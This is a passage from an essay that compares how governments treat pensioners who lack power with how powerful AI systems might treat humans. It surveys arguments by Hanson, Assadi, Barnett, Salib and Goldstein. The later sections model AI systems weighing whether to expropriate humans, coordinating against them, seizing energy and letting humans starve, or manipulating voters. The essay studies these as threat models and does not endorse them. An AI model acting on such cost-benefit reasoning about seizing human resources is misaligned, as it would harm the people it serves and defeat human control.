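A court challenge ended the remaining inequality. In 2010 France introduced a procedure that lets people challenge an existing law as unconstitutional during a lawsuit. The frozen pensions were the first case, according to the Constitutional Council's *Commentaire de la décision n° 2010-1 QPC* (2010). On 28 May 2010 the Council found that the laws violated the principle of equality. The Council would have allowed pensions to vary with living costs in the country of residence, but not between French and foreign pensioners living in the same country. Parliament repealed all the freezes and introduced equal rates from 1 January 2011, according to the Assemblée nationale.

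The Moroccan freeze lasted exactly 50 years. A soldier who was 18 in 1944 turned 85 in the year it ended. The delay made equality much cheaper, because no new soldiers were joining the group and fewer of the old ones were alive to collect. In Britain, by contrast, people keep emigrating. Hansard (2000) reports 470,000 frozen pensions and a cost of £300 million a year to raise them to the full rate. By 2022 there were still about 480,000, but the estimated cost had tripled, so a British government that raises them now takes on a larger and more lasting expense.

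### Filipino veterans

In July 1941, when the Philippines was under American rule, President Franklin Roosevelt called its army into US service. Around 250,000 Filipinos fought in that army or in guerrilla units that the Americans later recognised. They had good reason to expect the same benefits as other US veterans.

Congress changed the terms in February 1946, a few months before the Philippines became independent. The Rescission Act declared that service in the Philippine army did not count as active American service for most veterans' benefits. Congress gave the Philippine army $200 million instead. Disabled veterans and the families of the dead could still claim compensation, but at one Philippine peso, worth 50 cents, for every dollar an American would have received. President Harry Truman signed the larger spending law that contained the act, but said that the United States still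 had a moral obligation to these men. They had no vote in American elections, and the Philippines' only representative in Congress was a non-voting delegate, whose post ended with independence.

A federal judge found the exclusion unconstitutional in 1989, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 1991 in *Quiban v. Veterans Administration*. The court held that Congress needed only a rational basis for treating people in a territory differently, a test that few benefit laws fail.

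Veterans who came to the United States did better. In 1990 Congress made it easier for them to become citizens, and in 2000 it granted full disability compensation to those who lived in the country as citizens or permanent residents. In 2009 it used its economic stimulus law to give each surviving veteran a single payment of $15,000 if he was an American citizen and $9,000 if he was not. Veterans who took the money had to give up any further claim based on their service, except for benefits they were already eligible for. If a veteran had died before he could apply, his widow received nothing.

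The government approved about 19,000 of roughly 42,000 claims. It often denied claims because it could not find records confirming the veteran's service. Fewer than a tenth of the original soldiers received a payment. The $9,000 comes to about $12 a month when spread over the 63 years from 1946 to 2009.

These men had been promised rewards for military service rather than a pension for contributions, so their case resembles Social Security less than the British one does. But it shows how long a legislature can leave an acknowledged debt unpaid when the creditors live elsewhere. By the end, they also had an influential ally in Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, a veteran of the same war who had just become chairman of the committee that controls federal spending.

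### Pensions without competitive elections

Democracies spend no more on pensions than dictatorships do. When Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin compared countries with similar incomes and populations, they found that democracies, if anything, spent slightly less and increased their spending more slowly. Democracy also had little effect on how governments divided their pension budgets. Democracies were more likely to cap the earnings on which people pay contributions, but both kinds of government were equally likely to use benefit formulas that encourage people to retire.

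*Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2003), by the same economists, covers a wider set of policies in 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. Democracies and nondemocracies differ most clearly in policies that keep rulers in office, such as censorship. Such comparisons are difficult because democracies are usually richer and have older populations. South America is useful because political and economic conditions are less closely linked there than elsewhere. In *Social spending and democracy*, Gil and Mulligan (2016) again found that democracies there spent the same or somewhat less on social programmes. Pensions also took up a growing share of social spending, and some of their evidence suggests that this shift was stronger in countries that began as dictatorships.

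These results are limited evidence about pensioners without a vote. In a dictatorship, the workers who pay for pensions have no effective vote either, so retirees are no weaker relative to them. Workers there also grow old and have parents to support. British pensioners in Canada and Moroccan veterans, by contrast, could not vote, while the people paying for their pensions could. National budgets also do not show which retirees get the money.

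In China in 2023, retired urban employees received an average pension of roughly 3,700 yuan a month. The scheme for rural residents and city dwellers without formal jobs paid more than 170 million people an average of about 220 yuan a month, around a seventeenth as much. Many of these people had farmed all their lives. They outnumber retired urban employees, so being few does not explain their small pensions.

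Part of the gap reflects contributions. Urban workers and their employers pay a large share of wages into the system, while rural workers often pay a few hundred yuan a year and the government covers most of the cost. But older farmers had supported the state in other ways, since it bought their grain at low prices for decades and taxed farming until 2006. It introduced a national rural pension programme only in 2009, with a minimum pension of 55 yuan a month. Neither group can vote the government out, but urban retirees can protest more easily, as thousands did in Wuhan in February 2023 over cuts to their medical benefits. Rural pensioners have much less chance to do this because they live far apart in villages.

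### Numbers, votes, expectations and sympathy

Payers might keep a promise to recipients because there are many recipients, because recipients can vote, because payers expect to become recipients themselves, or because payers feel sympathy for them. Most of the groups described here differ in several of these ways at once.

| Recipients | Compared with payers | Could they vote? | Do payers expect to join them? | Outcome |
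|---|---|---|---|---|
| US retirees, 1950–1972 | Few, but growing | Yes | Yes | Large increases |
| British pensioners in Canada | Few | Many could not until 2024 | Rarely | No increases |
| British pensioners in the US | Few | Many could not until 2024 | Rarely | Full increases |
| French colonial veterans | Few | No | No | Equal pensions after up to 50 years |
| Filipino veterans | Few | Not unless they became US citizens | No | Partial payment after 63 years |
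| Chinese rural retirees | Many | No competitive elections | Rural workers do | Very small pensions |

Being few in number does not by itself protect pensioners. Paying the French veterans or the British pensioners in full would have cost each taxpayer very little, which by Becker's argument should have made it easy, but governments refused for decades. Low cost seems to help groups that already have some influence. Congress could raise Social Security benefits repeatedly because there were few beneficiaries, but it did not do so until they were becoming an important part of the electorate.

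The value of a vote is harder to judge. The British rule change of 2024 comes closest to isolating it, because emigrants gained the vote while their numbers, their pensions and taxpayers' attitudes stayed much the same. If governments still refuse increases after several more elections, that will suggest a vote is worth little to a group this small and scattered. Comparing Canada with the United States shows that a treaty can substitute for a vote. The Filipino veterans who became American citizens gained a vote and larger payments, but they also lived among the people who decided on those payments, so the effect of voting is hard to separate from the effect of living there.

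None of the real cases separates the effect of workers expecting to draw a pension from the effect of pensioners having a vote. American workers expected to become retirees, but American retirees could also vote. The foreign soldiers could not vote, and the people paying for their pensions did not expect to receive the same ones. Only the doubling example changes expectations alone. They determine the outcome there, partly because voters in the example care only about their own money. A better real test would be a group of pensioners who can vote but whose pensions depend on people who know they will never draw one.

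France in 2006 is the best evidence that sympathy can help pensioners with little power. The colonial veterans gained no votes that year, and French taxpayers were no more likely to become colonial soldiers themselves, yet a film and the president's support led to a unanimous vote in the veterans' favour. The earlier court ruling and the declining number of survivors probably made that vote easier to win. Sympathy has done less for Anne Puckridge, a British veteran of the Second World War who worked until she was 76 and then moved to Canada to be near her daughter. More than 140,000 people signed a petition asking the prime minister to meet her in 2024, but he did not. She is now 101 and gets £76.50 a week, while the full basic pension in Britain is £184.90.

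## Would powerful AI systems have the same reasons to honour human claims?

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to eventually do nearly all paid work, while humans live off what they already own. Humans would then resemble retirees, who produce little and could not fight off everyone of working age. Workers still do not take retirees' property, and these writers hope powerful AI systems would leave humans alone for similar reasons. Their arguments assume AI systems that have lasting goals and plan ahead to achieve them.

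### Hanson: who would be next?

In a 2009 blog post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, the economist Robin Hanson compared humans living alongside powerful AI systems to retirees living alongside workers. Any majority could agree to kill or enslave a small group, such as retirees, and take its property. Hanson thinks this rarely happens because it is hard to organise, and because a majority that has done it once can do it again more easily, which gives everyone who took part more reason to worry about being next. People with close ties to the rest of society are especially hard to attack, because they hear about the plan early and can retaliate or suggest another victim. Hanson therefore wants AI systems to live under the same laws as humans. If they do, and gain power gradually and peacefully, he sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for workers to exterminate retirees.

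How well the fear of being the next victim deters seizures depends on how much wealth each seizure destroys. Suppose ten groups own 100 each, and nine of them seize everything the tenth has. Each of the nine now owns about 111. If they know that a second victim will be chosen at random, each has a one in nine chance of losing everything and an eight in nine chance of sharing the proceeds, so it still expects about 111 on average. Only groups that dislike risk would hold back. But if each seizure destroys half of the wealth taken, the nine own about 106 each after the first and expect slightly less than 100 after the second, so they would have done better to leave the tenth group alone.

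Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, argues that expropriation does destroy wealth on this scale. In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, he asks why the other 49 American states don't divide up Alaska's property, worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution, and they would win a war. His main answer is that people elsewhere would expect to be next and would stop working and investing. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, he cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though a civil war caused part of the decline.

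### Barnett and Assadi: AI systems become obsolete too

Assadi and Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, add a reason for AI systems to protect the unproductive in particular. New systems will keep outclassing old ones. Like the humans, an AI system that has earned money and then become obsolete will own property but produce nothing. If AI systems had already made it normal to rob the unproductive, newer systems could rob the obsolete one too.

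Assadi imagines an economy with humans at the bottom and weak, medium and strong AI systems above them. If the stronger systems propose to take from humans, the weak ones should object, because they will be the next to become useless. Even strong systems that never become obsolete might hesitate, since the weaker ones that work for them could strike or demand higher wages. The argument doesn't depend on humans working, but it does require AI systems to have property to lose. Assadi would therefore give those with consistent goals the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things such as land and shares.

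A simple condition shows how strong the deterrent has to be. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AI systems divide it in proportion to what they own themselves. If *h* is 20%, an AI system with 80 ends up with 100. Let *q* be the amount by which this precedent raises its own chance of later losing everything. If it would otherwise keep its property for certain, it does better to leave humans alone when

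*q > h*

At a *q* of exactly 20%, the AI system expects 80 again, so it gains nothing. If humans own 1% of wealth, a *q* just over 1% is enough to deter it. The condition resembles the one for workers deciding whether to pay for a pension, with *h* in place of 1/*N*. Deterring an AI system that discounts a distant loss takes a higher *q*. AI systems have the most to gain from robbing humans while humans still own most of the world's wealth, although they may also depend on humans more at that stage.

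One critic objected that a single AI system's theft would hardly affect what later systems do, so each might as well steal before the others. Barnett replied that the law deals with individual theft, while taking from a whole group is a collective decision whose makers would consider the precedent. This is reasonable, but it treats AI systems as one decision-maker, much as Boldrin and Rustichini treat each generation of voters.

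### Salib and Goldstein: trade is worth more than war

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from a more hostile situation. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a game in which humans and AI systems have different goals and neither side can trust the other:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
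| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing power. If AI systems have the right to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, both sides can keep trading. In the example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

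This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would merely increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth over 0.06% less than the one before because it comes later, the total never reaches 5,000, however many exchanges there are. That is a discount rate of about 20% a year with one exchange a day, or about 3% with one a week. The payoffs are only illustrative, but an AI system that discounts the future heavily might prefer to attack even if trade could continue for ever. Peace, like a pension system, is also only one possible equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to attack still does best to attack too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

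Humans and AI systems can still trade after AI systems become better than humans at everything. Suppose an AI system could maintain a server with an hour of chip time, but would earn 100 by using that hour for something else. If a human will do the job for goods that cost the AI system 20, the AI system should hire the human. But humans need energy to live. If AI systems are short of energy instead of chips, keeping the human alive may take energy that is worth more than the human's work. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

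Assadi points out that Salib and Goldstein's proposal assumes AI systems will want human labour, while his does not. In their account, humans are more like employees than retirees. Salib and Goldstein say that if human work is not valuable, trade protects humans only until they have sold the resources AI systems want.

### Could AI systems single out humans?

Filan suggests that AI systems could separate those who do useful work from those who do none. Assadi answers that the systems that are useful today will eventually become useless. Filan replies that developers might design AI systems that are easy to upgrade, and that such systems might never have to retire. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan expects this to be harder, because nobody designed the human brain to accept upgrades.

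Assadi also argues that even a perfectly engineered system could become obsolete by losing its market, because fashions and ways of doing business may keep changing after technology has stopped improving. He speculates that AI systems might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but doesn't rely on this. A company that builds an AI system to work would presumably prefer one with no such wish.

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson discusses emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. In his scenario, their minds would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a century or two of experience, and they would retire to a slower life. They would then share retired humans' interest in avoiding wars and revolutions. It is much less clear that AI systems built in other ways would age like this.

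If AI systems never become unproductive, robbing humans barely raises their own risk, so *q* is close to zero. It may also be close to zero for systems that do become obsolete, if everybody understands that only humans will be robbed. The pension record suggests that a majority can treat one group badly for decades without making others feel threatened. Neither France's freeze on colonial soldiers' pensions nor Britain's freeze on pensions paid in Canada gave other retirees much reason to fear for their own. But freezing a pension is far less drastic than seizing all of a group's property, so it gives others less cause for alarm.

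Critics of the retiree comparison say that workers don't expropriate retirees because they expect to grow old themselves, love their parents and would find it hard to coordinate. None of these reasons might apply to AI systems. For example, much more intelligent systems might soon work out how to coordinate. Assadi replies that rational parties can still fail to agree, because they hide information from each other and cannot bind their future selves. He expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans, but not perfectly.

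*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems could coordinate with one another and leave humans out. One system might also defeat all its competitors, or several might build a joint successor, and either outcome would remove the need for property rights among AI systems. *Against Coercion* (2026) instead predicts many separate systems that would value a shared legal order as protection from each other, though that order would protect humans only if it included them.

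Assadi accepts that his proposal offers little protection against a single AI system that rapidly overtakes the rest of the world. Largely for this reason, he puts the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% even if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Filan also worries that one expropriation could lead to others. If each of 100 AI systems independently had a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police each other to protect the system they all rely on.

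Assadi himself does not want to rely too heavily on the comparison with retirees, because humans have special norms about old people. If retirees are safe mainly because younger people love or respect them, their safety is weak evidence about how AI systems would treat humans.

### Owning property and receiving a pension

These writers mostly defend property. Hanson imagines retired humans living on their investments and warns that those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. A public pension, by contrast, is a yearly transfer whose size a majority can lawfully change. Barnett expects that humans might keep government welfare as well as their capital, but the arguments about theft apply much less strongly to welfare.

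Suppose one person gets 40 a year from shares worth 1,000, and another gets 40 a year from a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which the government funds by taxing AI systems. If the government seizes a tenth of the first person's shares, every other shareholder has reason to worry, including AI systems that own shares. If it cuts the basic income to 36, the second person loses just as much, but no shareholder is threatened and the AI systems that pay the tax gain. Both kinds of income depend on AI systems accepting human laws, as *give ais a stake in the future*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues. But AI systems could fully respect those laws and still support a lawful cut in the basic income.

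Rich countries have often cut pensions since the 1990s while still protecting property rights. As the comparison assumes, workers very rarely dispossess retirees altogether, but they often agree to give them less. If AI systems behaved in the same way, humans who relied on transfers could lose a large part of their income even if the AI systems never revolted or seized anyone's property.

The same could happen in a negotiation over property. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between humans and AI systems would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so each should accept any peaceful division that gives it more. But suppose AI systems have a 95% chance of winning. They can then expect 76% from fighting and humans 4%, so both sides would still do better with a settlement that left humans with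 5%. Assadi agrees that partial expropriation can be economically rational.

Property and transfers differ only in degree. A government can tax property, and a tax on the land under people's homes would cost AI systems much less than a tax on all shares. Property can also do worse than pensions, as it did for some of Detroit's financial creditors. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which AI systems disregard human property altogether and set human incomes as they like, possibly at zero. Shares and basic income would then be equally worthless. The paper's analysis of redistribution assumes that humans avoid this outcome.

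### Numbers and votes

If AI systems greatly outnumber humans, each would have to pay very little to support them. Economic growth could reduce the burden further. An economy that grows by 10% a year is about 117 times larger after 50 years, so giving humans as much as the whole world produces today would then take less than 1% of output. Growth reduces the burden in this way only if humans are promised a fixed amount of purchasing power rather than a fixed share of output.

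It also assumes that humans don't use much of whatever AI systems are short of. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns of conflict over energy, land and minerals, and humans with a small share of the money could still use a large share of one of these. Britain's frozen pensions show that low cost is not in itself a reason to pay.

Whether votes would protect humans depends on who can vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. If only humans vote, they can set their own basic income at the expense of AI systems, which is more power than retirees have in any country. But this protection assumes that AI systems would obey laws they had no part in making and would not manipulate voters.

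Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote. They note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property and contracts without a vote, because very high taxes on them would destroy the gains from trade. If AI systems controlled the government, they would have the same reason to protect humans' property and contracts only as long as humans had something valuable to sell.

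If AI systems get the vote, humans may quickly lose their majority. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and humans become a minority of the electorate, with little power even if they vote as a bloc. AI systems can copy themselves, and if one billion AI voters doubled in number every year, they would match eight billion humans in three years. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because a huge population of copies might coordinate easily against humans.

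### Expecting to receive, and sympathy

AI systems that expect to become obsolete and live off their savings would have a selfish reason to protect property, much as workers who expect a pension have a selfish reason to protect pensions. This assumes that the systems' goals extend beyond their useful lives and that they expect newer systems to treat them as they have treated humans. They would have much less reason to pay for a basic income, because they could vote to abolish every transfer and still want later systems to respect their savings. On basic income, their position would be closer to that of French taxpayers, who never expected to draw a colonial soldier's pension.

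A government could try to change this by promising the same basic income to obsolete AI systems. Working AI systems would then resemble workers who expect a pension. But AI systems that can copy themselves could multiply the number of recipients almost without limit, so the government would have to restrict copying or pay one income to each group of copies. Even then, working AI systems would have to believe that their successors would keep paying, and the theory of pensions cannot explain how they would come to believe it.

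Sympathy could help people with no property, no vote and nothing to sell. Assadi thinks Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, already has something like a love of humans, but Filan doubts that this is much evidence about other companies' models. Sympathy would also have to last, and Assadi expects values to drift as developers make and copy successive generations of AI systems, so later ones may care less about humans than the first ones did. He proposes giving AI systems property rights partly to protect humans from later systems that no longer care, and agrees that these rights would be much less useful if developers could guarantee permanent goodwill.
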